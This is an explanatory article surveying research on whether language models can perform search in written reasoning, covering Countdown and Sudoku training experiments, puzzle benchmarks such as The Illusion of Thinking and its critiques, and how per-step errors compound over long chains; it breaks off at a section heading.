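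The training data recorded one search program's attempt at each problem. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which that attempt had failed. Much of that gain may come from switching search methods, because another program might have succeeded on the same problem. The models solved only about 4% of another 10,000 problems that none of the 12 programs had solved.

Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, used the known solutions to produce better searches for the model to learn from. They first gave a model trained with Gandhi's method the opening moves of a solution as a hint. It solved 73% of training problems when given one move and 92% when given two. However, the model assigned these hinted traces a lower probability than the text it generates on its own, and training on unlikely text can make a model worse at what it already does well.

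Their method therefore takes a failed search trace, replaces one of the explored branches with the correct move, deletes everything that follows, and lets the model continue from there. If the model fails again, the method inserts the next correct move in the same way. The resulting traces contain realistic mistakes and end in a solution.

After training on such traces and then with reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. Reinforcement learning without the guided traces reached 65% and 66%. Moon and colleagues also rewarded the model for reaching each intermediate step of the solution, which added less than one percentage point. For four-number Countdown, the known solutions helped more when they were used in worked examples than when they were used to assign rewards.

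### One long search or many short attempts

Gandhi's comparison gave each model one attempt per problem. This favours the search model, which can write thousands of tokens trying alternatives, while the other model writes only three moves. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both approaches the same amount of computation.

For Countdown with four numbers, they trained a backtracking model of 17 million parameters on depth-first traces. They trained a direct model of the same size on only the successful traces, with the wrong branches removed. For Sudoku, they trained two models of 38 million parameters in the same way, on difficult boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled. The program that wrote the Sudoku traces combined depth-first search with seven techniques that human players use.

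At test time, the backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many independent, randomly varied answers, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Short answers take less compute per token because attention needs more compute as the text gets longer. On 200 unseen problems from each game, the direct model did better at Countdown and the backtracking model did better at Sudoku.

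Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown solution has three moves, so a model that fails loses little work by starting again. A Sudoku solution has about 60 cells to fill, and one wrong digit makes the whole solution wrong. As a rough illustration, a model that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step would complete three steps without an error in 73% of attempts, but 60 steps in only 0.2%. A model that can backtrack needs to undo only its wrong choices. Real Sudoku is easier than this illustration suggests, because the rules determine many of the cells.

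The search program used as the teacher was also better at Sudoku, where it solved 98% of the boards, than at Countdown, where it solved only 57% of the problems. The Countdown backtracking model inherited this weakness and tended to follow many wrong paths on the same problems as the program. The direct model had never seen those paths, and most of the problems it could solve took it ten attempts or fewer.

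Two changes improved the backtracking model for Countdown. Training it on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but it still did worse than the direct model. Leaving out the last search step of each branch, so that the model had to work out that step internally, made the two models perform about equally. Writing down every step can therefore waste tokens on calculations that a model could do internally.

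After reinforcement learning, the Countdown backtracking model reached a success rate of nearly 70% with the longest traces, well above that of the program it had imitated, and it no longer followed that program's order of search. The direct model's first-attempt success rate rose to just over 40%, but its answers became more alike, so extra attempts helped it less than before.

The success of independent attempts at Countdown is only partly relevant to whether a model can search reliably in writing. The scoring requires a way to check every answer, which is easy for Countdown and Sudoku but not for all problems. Separate attempts also share no information, so they can repeat the same failure, and no number of them can prove that a puzzle has no solution.

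### Writing down where a branch begins

The traces in these experiments differ in how much of the search tree they record. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, isolated one item, the state from which each new move starts. In a grid puzzle, a plain trace might read:

```
up   → (6,6)
up   → (5,6)
left → (6,5)
```

The last line looks like a continuation from (5,6), but the player has gone back to (6,6) and moved left from there. LinTree gives every state a number and begins each line with the number of the state being extended, called a parent pointer:

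```
0  up   → 1 (6,6)
1  up   → 2 (5,6)
1  left → 3 (6,5)
```

The researchers adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained general language model with about 600 million parameters. They trained it on three puzzles: rearranging stacks of four to ten blocks, finding a way through a 10×10 grid with obstacles, and a version of Sokoban in which the player pushes two boxes onto marked squares. For each puzzle, the model first learned from 20,000 problems to imitate best-first search, which always extends the most promising state on the frontier. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct solutions and penalised extra steps.

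For comparison, the team also ran best-first search with an ordinary program that used the same language model only to judge the possible moves. The table gives the success rate on each puzzle after reinforcement learning, followed by the average number of search steps.

| Puzzle | Written search, no pointers | Written search, parent pointers | Search run by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3%, 8.3 steps | 100%, 7.3 steps | 99.8%, 8.6 steps |
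| Grid | 94.9%, 14.8 steps | 100%, 14.3 steps | 100%, 17.0 steps |
| Sokoban | 85.9%, 63.5 steps | 89.6%, 52.8 steps | 99.1%, 64.1 steps |

Pointers improved the success rate and shortened the search on all three puzzles. With them, a small model working in text matched the program on two puzzles but still fell well behind on Sokoban. When the researchers enforced the rules from outside the model, preventing it from generating illegal moves, its success rate on Sokoban rose from 89.6% to 98.9%. This eliminated about nine-tenths of its failures there, which suggests that following the rules was a bigger problem than choosing branches.

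Many failures without pointers happened after the search had succeeded. On the grid puzzle, the model failed on 5.1% of grids, but in 94% of those failures the trace had visited a complete route to the goal and the model then copied out a wrong one. The search itself therefore missed the goal on only about 0.3% of grids. Kang and colleagues also found that neither format worked unless the grid traces recorded attempts to walk into walls. They suggest that the pattern was harder to learn without these entries because the order of moves in the trace no longer matched the heuristic that had produced it.

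Other groups have made the structure of the search explicit. For its models trained from scratch, *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) supplied the complete list of unvisited states at every step. This made the task easier, because the model only had to pick a number from the list and did not have to reconstruct the list itself. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) introduced special tokens that mark branches, and trained on complete search trees that included the failed attempts. According to the conference abstract, their model solved every problem in the Game of 24, which is Countdown with a target of 24, while a baseline that wrote its reasoning as one sequence solved 17%.

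How a network represents word order also matters. The same short stretch of search can occur near the beginning of a trace or thousands of tokens later, and the model should treat it the same way in both places. Absolute position encoding marks each token with its place in the text, so moving the stretch changes how its tokens attend to one another. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, which stays the same when the stretch moves.

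Zhang and colleagues trained 54 transformers on written Countdown searches and found that rotary encoding did better in 25 of 27 matched pairs. The accuracies of 42% and 54% mentioned earlier come from models of the same depth and width that differed in positional encoding. Rotary encoding is now common in large language models, so they should largely avoid this weakness. When Saparov's group tried rotary encoding, however, their models still had difficulty with larger graphs.

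### Recognising a dead end

A searcher also has to judge whether the current branch can still succeed. That judgement depends only on the current state, but a language model receives the whole history and may learn to rely on irrelevant parts of it. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) tested this on 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list of three-variable clauses is satisfied. A small network that received only features of the current state solved nearly all the problems. Transformers trained on the full traces of a solver failed to learn the same rule. Training to predict the next token rewards the use of any helpful clue, including clues about the route the search took, and these mislead the model when a different route leads to the same state.

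The history in a trace therefore helps the model find where to return, but it can impair the model's judgment of the search's current status. The LinTree result is consistent with this, because pointers help the model locate the relevant state in the history.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked inside a network for a representation of whether its reasoning is correct. They trained a three-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a version of Countdown with six numbers, not all of which must be used, and a target between 100 and 999. The training traces came from a heuristic search program and included a marker that restores an earlier state whenever the search abandons a branch. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one trace multiplies 6 by 75, goes back, and then finds 10×50−75.

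The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the target was still reachable from the current state and whether the trace would end in a correct answer. The probes predicted both well above chance. Near the end of the trace, a probe scored a successful trace higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because by then the text often shows whether the search has found the target, but the probes also did better than chance early on.

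Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the model's reasoning by altering its activity in the direction associated with being on the right track. They used several methods to find the direction and applied the change in many places, but nothing they tried helped consistently. They tested only one kind of intervention, so the model may still use the information about dead ends that the probe detects, but in another form.

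### A solver that fails on solved puzzles

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small GPT on the 15-puzzle, a 4×4 version of the 8-puzzle. A program solved a million random boards by a fixed method, and the model learned to continue each starting board with the program's list of moves. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it played exactly the same moves as the program.

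The model carried out a procedure rather than searching, since it wrote no alternatives and never backtracked. Its state tracking is still impressive, because the text contains only the starting board and the number of the tile that moves at each step, never an updated board. One solution ran to 88 moves, and the model had to work out the positions of the gap and the tiles throughout. Given enough practice on one puzzle, a small transformer can evidently learn to track a state over many moves without writing it down.

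Yet the model failed on a board one move from the solution. On a board that was already solved, it made several moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Only about one in three million arrangements is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably included none.

The naive graphs of Saparov and colleagues had the opposite gap, with too few long problems, and models trained on them failed in the same way. In both cases the sampling method almost entirely left out a region of the state space, though the training data looked like a fair sample. The balanced graphs suggest generating the rare cases on purpose as a remedy. This is possible for a puzzle with known rules, but much harder when nobody can list the kinds of state that a search may reach.

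### Whether larger models search better

Whether a larger model performs better depends on what limits it. Qin's group repeated their experiments with networks of 3, 17, 38 and 144 million parameters. The Countdown backtracking model did not improve with size, because even the 17-million-parameter version was already close to the success rate of its training traces. The direct model was not limited in this way and kept improving, so its lead grew. On Sudoku, where the traces solved almost every board, both models improved with size and the backtracking model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank when both were given more computation.

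When Zhang's group doubled the width of their models without adding layers, the best accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. With absolute position encoding, deep models were more accurate than wide ones in all 18 comparisons at the medium and large scales, by up to 11 points. Rotary encoding reduced that gap to under one point. Saparov and colleagues found that bigger networks did not learn larger graphs more easily, which is compatible with these results, but neither group trained a model close in size to a deployed language model.

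Kang's group tested parent pointers on only one model, so their results do not show how the benefit changes with model size. The experiments therefore give better evidence about data and trace format than about scale. Changing the training examples or the notation raised success rates by several percentage points, and sometimes far more, in otherwise identical networks.

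## Puzzle tests of large models working without tools

Outsiders cannot choose what a large commercial model is trained on, but they can test it on larger and larger versions of a puzzle and record where it starts to fail. The best-known test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. Critics replied within the month, and the group answered several of them in a revised version. Later studies have tried other puzzles and newer models.

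### From contest mathematics to puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues began with mathematics. They compared reasoning models with close relatives that answer without a long chain-of-thought. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and the other was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from. Both members of a pair had the same total token budget, so the non-thinking model could make many short attempts. The researchers measured the chance that at least one attempt was right.

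On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, thinking and non-thinking models did about equally well. The gap between them was slightly wider on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, and wider still on the 2025 contest. The 2025 problems may have needed more reasoning, but human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data. Researchers can't vary the difficulty of a past contest to test which explanation is right.

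The group therefore turned to four puzzles whose size, N, they could change while the rules stayed the same:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty square between them, and must swap sides. A checker can only go forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
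- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A simulator checked every move. Any legal route to the goal counted, even a roundabout one, but a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

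### Three regimes and a collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the thinking models did better, and on large ones both scored zero, whatever their token budget. The group then tested o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Each model's accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero at a size that depended on the model.

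The table gives rough collapse points for the thinking models. The Blocks World figure is for DeepSeek-R1. The last column counts every arrangement of the pieces, including some that the rules forbid.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves needed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 | 128 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 of each colour | 24 | 630 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 | 2,187 or 6,561 |
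| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 30 | about 10<sup>35</sup> |

The models failed soonest on the puzzles with the fewest states. On Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made about 100 correct moves before its first error, but on River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are scarce on the web. River Crossing also requires more search. Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World can be solved by a direct procedure, whereas someone who doesn't know the answer to a River Crossing puzzle has to try crossings and reject the ones that don't lead to a solution.

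Both small puzzles can be searched in text within the 64,000-token limit, provided the model keeps an accurate visited set. With three pairs and a boat for two, the 128 arrangements allow 864 crossings before any safety check. At the 30 tokens per move assumed earlier for Countdown, writing them all out would take about 26,000 tokens. Checker Jumping never has more than two legal moves, one for each colour, so a full search with four checkers a side covers at most 1,260 moves, or about 38,000 tokens. The models that failed on these puzzles therefore had room for the search but failed to carry it out.

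### Less effort on harder puzzles

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains-of-thought. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although most were still well below their output limit. The drop in length was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a basic limit on how far the models can scale up their reasoning.

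Alex Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the results show the models have some awareness of their own length limits. A model aware that it cannot list thousands of moves may reasonably stop early. This fits Tower of Hanoi with many disks, but it is a poor explanation for Checker Jumping, where even ten checkers a side need only 120 moves.

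In its reasoning text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution to small puzzles early and then went on to consider wrong ones. On the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, it wrote the three-move solution and then checked it at least six more times, at one point reconsidering the wording of the goal. On medium puzzles it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. On large puzzles it never found a correct solution, and it often stuck to an early mistake.

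In a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs, the model tried alternatives and backtracked, as a search does, but it made errors when checking whether states were legal. Three times it rejected a legal position because it had lost track of which bank an agent was on. It then accepted an illegal plan, in which the third crossing leaves the first actor with the second agent while the first agent is across the river.

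### Room to write the moves

If each move takes about ten tokens, listing every move of a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 10,000 for ten, and 82,000 for thirteen, which is over the output limit. The original version of the paper included puzzles that large, and no model could have solved them in the required format. Lawsen argues that such tests measure output limits, and that evaluators should learn to tell "reasoning from typing".

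The revised version drops every size above 12 disks, but 12 may also be too large. The prompt instructs the model to write the complete list of moves in its final answer and whenever it considers a solution in its reasoning. Two lists for 12 disks would take about 82,000 tokens.

However, this objection does not explain why accuracy collapses where it does. Two full move lists for eight disks take only about 5,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before space became a problem.

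### River crossings with no solution

A more serious fault in the original River Crossing tests was that some of the puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, and under the rules a boat that size cannot get six or more pairs across. The researchers scored models as failing these puzzles. Even a model that correctly reported that a puzzle was unsolvable would have scored zero, because the scoring accepted only a list of crossings.

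The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* covers fewer than six pairs. The researchers explain that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the problem, but they don't say outright that those in the earlier version were impossible. Their remaining argument is sound, because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. The deleted results extended the curve but didn't change where it fell.

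### Carrying out a recipe

Tower of Hanoi needs no search. A recursive procedure solves it by moving the top N−1 disks to the spare peg, the largest disk to its destination, and then the N−1 disks onto the largest. When Shojaee and colleagues put this procedure in the prompt, accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising because following a method should be easier than discovering one.

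Critics had a simpler explanation: the models already knew the procedure, which is in countless textbooks. Supplying it would then add nothing, and the difficulty would lie in carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake. Even a small, constant error rate can produce an abrupt collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete five disks in 73% of attempts, seven disks in 28%, eight in 8% and nine in under 1%.

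*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this reading using ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. The models had to give only the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the required part grew longer, as in the Apple study, and the curve fitted what small random errors would produce as they accumulate.

Shojaee's group answered the critics by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found that supplying an algorithm did not help. But the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, while the Checker Jumping algorithm is a depth-first search, which tries each possible move for each checker in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching. The result is evidence that the models could not carry out a written search over a few hundred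 states, but it is only weak evidence about whether they can follow a procedure that specifies every move. *LEAD* (2026) has a cleaner design. Its prompt contains the optimal strategy for both puzzles, and the model must write the resulting state after every move, so the researchers can distinguish a wrong choice of move from a wrong state update.

The revised paper also tests whether random sampling caused the errors. A language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, but when temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero, it always takes the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero. On Tower of Hanoi it collapsed slightly earlier, failing at eight disks, where it had succeeded in 18% of attempts with random sampling.

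Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in sampling, but the model can still make wrong predictions. The model then writes nearly the same text on every attempt, and Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle of each size, so one wrong prediction brings the score for that size to zero. Such scores can be erratic: in Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 failed at four blocks at temperature zero, but with sampling it kept solving some puzzles until 30 blocks.

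Accumulated slips explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi well, but not those on River Crossing, where the first error came at the fourth move. If the model's only problem were copying and updating the state, it would be unlikely to average one error in a hundred moves on Tower of Hanoi and one in four on River Crossing.

### Whether the ban on tools creates the failure

Several critics objected that the failure comes entirely from the ban on tools, since a model that cannot list a thousand moves can still write a short program that lists them. Lawsen recommends accepting more than one form of answer, to separate whether a model understands a method from whether it can execute it.

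The Apple group rejects this objection because programs for all four puzzles probably appear in the training data, so running one would show little about how a model reasons. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about having to do integrals by hand when software can do them. Their answer is enough for the question of whether a model can search in text, which assumes that the model has no tools. They also doubt that a model that cannot perform the steps itself could write reliable code for them, but this is much less convincing. A Tower of Hanoi program is a few lines long, and writing it requires none of the bookkeeping that running it by hand does. How much models gain from code has to be measured separately.

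### Sliding tiles

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, which requires search. Each model got the same 50 random boards, ten from each of five difficulty bands, and could not use code or other tools. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and half an hour per answer, and any legal solution counted. They had to answer with only a list of tile numbers in the order the tiles should slide.

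Writing out every position would take millions of tokens, so a model needs a good heuristic, or a fixed method that puts the tiles in place one after another. The researchers tried three prompts:

- The zero-shot prompt gave only the rules and the goal.
- The chain-of-thought prompt added three worked examples, with the board rewritten after every move.
- The algorithm-of-thought prompt worked the same three examples as a simple search guided by how far the tiles were from home.

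When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, starting from the last legal board it had reached. In some runs it got no feedback, in others a description of the error, and in others both that description and the length of the shortest solution. In the last experiment, a program listed all the legal moves and the model only had to pick one. The program then updated the board and prompted the model again, up to 50 times.

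| Model | Best result, one attempt | Best result, up to three more attempts | Picking from legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompts mattered most for GPT-5-Thinking, which solved 8% of the boards with the rules alone, 22% with worked examples and 30% with the search examples. GPT-5-mini got worse with the longer prompts and sometimes declined to answer. Invalid moves were the main cause of failure for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama. Success did not fall steadily as solutions got longer, but each band of solution lengths had only ten boards, too few to support much interpretation.

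The 68% came from GPT-5-Thinking with the search examples and the fullest feedback. On the boards it solved, it took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. An outside program repaired the model's record of the board after each failure, so this is not end-to-end text reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both scored best with no feedback, so their gains came from the restored board and the extra tries.

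The zeros in the last column are the study's most striking result. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini more often reached the 50-move limit. It made nearly 47 legal moves on average but reduced the tiles' total distance from their goal positions by only about six squares. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to handle the rules themselves.

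However, the experiment also removed the model's memory of its search. Each call showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. The model could avoid undoing its last move, but without a visited set it could not recognise a board from ten moves earlier, and the run ended as soon as a board came up again. It also had no record of its plan. GPT-5-Thinking solved more boards when it worked in one continuous text, where both were available to it. The zeros measure single-move judgements made without memory, which were evidently too weak to reach a goal about 20 moves away.

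Bhatia's small transformer learned a fixed method that solves nearly all random boards of the larger 15-puzzle, so these results do not show that transformers cannot do the task. The commercial models of 2025 either had not learned such a method or could not run it accurately.

### Nine puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles. They kept Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, letter-for-digit sums, measuring water with two jugs, and Boolean satisfiability (the general form of 3-SAT). They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at five or six levels of difficulty, and checked every answer with a program.

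Their protocol does not mention code. They called the models through the developers' APIs, where a model normally cannot run code unless the caller enables it, so the answers probably came from text alone.

GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. The other four models did worse, and nearly half of Kimi K2's attempts produced no complete answer at all. The steepest general drop came between the third and fourth levels. The details vary a great deal by puzzle:

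| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to the sixth; most other models failed from the third |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable throughout; the others often broke down from the second level |
| Tower of Hanoi | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 survived the fourth level |
| Water jugs | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level; nobody solved the fifth |
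| Checker Jumping | GPT-5 Pro lasted longest; all had failed by the fifth or sixth level |
| Sudoku | GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved the first level; nobody solved any other |

River Crossing is the clearest case of models overcoming an earlier failure. In mid-2025 the leading reasoning models could not get three pairs across, but less than a year later two models solved every level. These two still broke down on Checker Jumping, which offers at most two moves at any point but has many dead ends.

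Every model solved the first three levels of the Rubik's Cube puzzle, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth, but these puzzles can be solved without search. The prompt describes each cube by the sequence of turns that scrambled it, so a model can solve the cube by reversing the sequence and inverting each turn, without tracking the cube's state.

Utsho and colleagues hypothesized that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse would point to pattern matching. The Tower of Hanoi calculation above undermines the second claim. Their own formula estimates success as the accuracy of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. If the solution doubles in length at each level of difficulty, the formula predicts an abrupt collapse even for a model that follows the method faithfully but makes occasional mistakes. Their finding that longer reasoning text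 at the harder levels did not reliably improve answers is firmer, and it agrees with the Apple group's observations.

### Sudoku and other pencil puzzles

Sudoku has become a standard test because solutions are easy to check and very hard to guess. In May 2025, *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, 2025) reported that leading models solved fewer than 15% of a set of Sudoku variants without help. In December 2025, a hobbyist gave 79 models one easy newspaper Sudoku with no code or tools, and seven solved it (*Sudoku Night*, 2025). His wife solved it in 59 seconds. One puzzle is weak evidence about any particular model, but 72 failures are decent evidence about the field at the time.

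*HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* (an application of the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench), by Karasawa and Ichikawa, compares large language models with HRM, a recurrent network, which repeats its internal computation. On one of the benchmark's puzzle sets, the latest language models did poorly, while HRM got a high proportion right.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed record for GPT-5, on a suite of 21 logic puzzles with four levels each and five boards per level. On ten of these puzzles, including Sudoku, it solved all 50 trivial boards, 38 easy ones, 33 normal ones and 4 hard ones. The four hard boards it solved were all Sudokus, so a good result on Sudoku doesn't imply a good result on similar puzzles.

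The same record shows a drop in effort like the one in the Apple study. On six of the ten puzzles, GPT-5 wrote less on hard boards than on normal ones:

| Puzzle | Normal: solved, tokens | Hard: solved, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 5 of 5, 7,250 | 4 of 5, 17,960 |
| Keen (arithmetic grid) | 5 of 5, 13,840 | 0 of 5, 40,030 |
| Dominosa (finding dominoes) | 5 of 5, 39,934 | 0 of 5, 21,611 |
| Mosaic (shading by number clues) | 4 of 5, 21,926 | 0 of 5, 8,904 |
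| Galaxies (symmetrical regions) | 0 of 5, 17,833 | 0 of 5, 5,402 |

The solution to each of these puzzles is one filled-in grid, which takes far fewer tokens than the reasoning. Answer length therefore cannot explain the drop in effort, though it might for Tower of Hanoi. Effort did not drop on every puzzle, since GPT-5 nearly tripled its effort on Keen and still solved nothing.

Scores were still low in mid-2026. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, listed the best results among 51 models on Pencil Puzzle Bench, which scores models on the exact moves that solve a puzzle. When models were asked directly for an answer, GPT-5.2 led on Sudoku with 20% and on Firefly, a line-drawing puzzle, with 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 led on a maze puzzle with 27%. No model solved any Sashigane puzzles, which ask for a grid divided into L-shapes.

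### The models of late 2026

A short program can solve any Sudoku at once, so a model that fails one was probably not running code, but a model that succeeds may have been. Whether a test prevented models from running code therefore matters more as models get stronger. Code use is harder to rule out with consumer chat services, because many of them write and run programs without being asked. In *Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest*, the modes that could do this clearly beat the fast modes that could not.

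One test from the second half of 2026 certainly barred tools. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash puzzle boards with several correct answers and asked for the first one that came to mind. The models answered in a single turn of at most 8,192 tokens, with no retries or feedback. Between 98.0% and 99.9% of their responses were valid. The boards require little search, so the result mainly shows that current models reliably follow the rules of a small puzzle, which many 2025 models did not.

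Four other tests cover newer models but leave the role of code uncertain:

- *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) scores how coherently a model keeps track of a chess position. Anyone who knows the rules scores about 1, and the most basic failure is an illegal move, such as passing one piece through another.
- *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects puzzles that people wrote and a community of solvers checked.
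- Quesma (2026) had models play Baba Is You, a game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules.
- ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores.

| Test | Date | Results |
|---|---|---|
| *chessbench-llm-failures* | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 0.915; GPT-5.5 0.890; Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810; Claude Fable 5 0.764 |
| *Puzzling-Bench* | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 about 51%; Claude Opus 4.8 between 55% and 66%, depending on the sample |
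| ARC Prize (ARC-AGI-3) | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 100%; Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%; Claude Fable 5.2 97.7% |

The chess scores are probably text-only, because a model with access to a chess program would have no reason to attempt an illegal move. They suggest that state tracking was still imperfect in mid-2026, even among strong models that can all state the rules of chess. Newer models did not always score higher, as GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.5. A *Puzzling-Bench* score is weaker evidence about search, since a solver may fail a human-written puzzle by missing a pun or a hidden reference.

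ARC-AGI-3 has changed the most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A player who tried every possibility would need far more moves than a person, so the model must do much of its exploring before it acts. We can't tell from the scores whether it does so in its chain-of-thought or in code. The games also remove one of the four burdens of written search, because they display the new state after each move, whereas a model solving the 8-puzzle in a single answer has to work out every board itself. Baba Is You, which Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played turn by turn, also displays each new state.

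No published study appears to have tested the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 or Gemini 4 families on sliding tiles, Sudoku or crosswords without code. GPT-5-Thinking's 30% score on the 8-puzzle is a year old, and today's models may do better, but a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't establish that they can solve the same 50 boards in text.

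## Measurements of how errors grow with the length of a chain

A model that can do any single step of a search may still fail at the whole search, because a long exact computation is correct only if nearly every step is correct. How far the model gets depends on its error rate per step and on whether that rate stays the same as the text grows.

### Why small errors ruin long computations

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 10 steps without an error in 90% of attempts, 100 steps in 37% and 1,000 steps in 0.004%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model with per-step accuracy p has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model complete about ten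 times as many steps with the same chance of success, but it barely changes accuracy on short questions.

Written searches need very low error rates. The complete search of a four-number Countdown game visits 1,464 states, so to finish it without error half the time, a model can make only about one error per 2,100 steps on average. With five numbers, the limit is about one error per 85,000 steps.

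These figures are based on the assumption that any error ruins the attempt, but in a search the damage depends on where the error falls. Each first move in the four-number game leads to a state with 60 more states below it. If the model records that state with one wrong number, all 60 belong to a different game, and the model may reject a branch that contains the only solution or accept a solution that isn't one. The same error on a last move spoils only one result. An error in the starting position does the most damage, because a model that miscopies that position when backtracking and then works from the copy spoils every branch it has yet to try.

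Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, measured per-step accuracy on tasks of 5 to 50 steps, using five models that don't write long chains-of-thought by default. Accuracy varied widely by task. When the models had to track a 3×3 grid through rotations, swaps and shifts, the best model got about 93% of steps right, which gives an even chance of completing about ten. When they had to track seven variables whose values kept changing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 98.7% of steps right and solved 55% of the 50-step problems. In the hardest task, ten agents formed alliances and rivalries, and each new link could change many others. The best per-step accuracy was 86%, which gives less than an even chance of completing five steps. Across the benchmark, about one correct final answer in seven followed a trace with a wrong step in it.

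### Accuracy by depth on permutation puzzles

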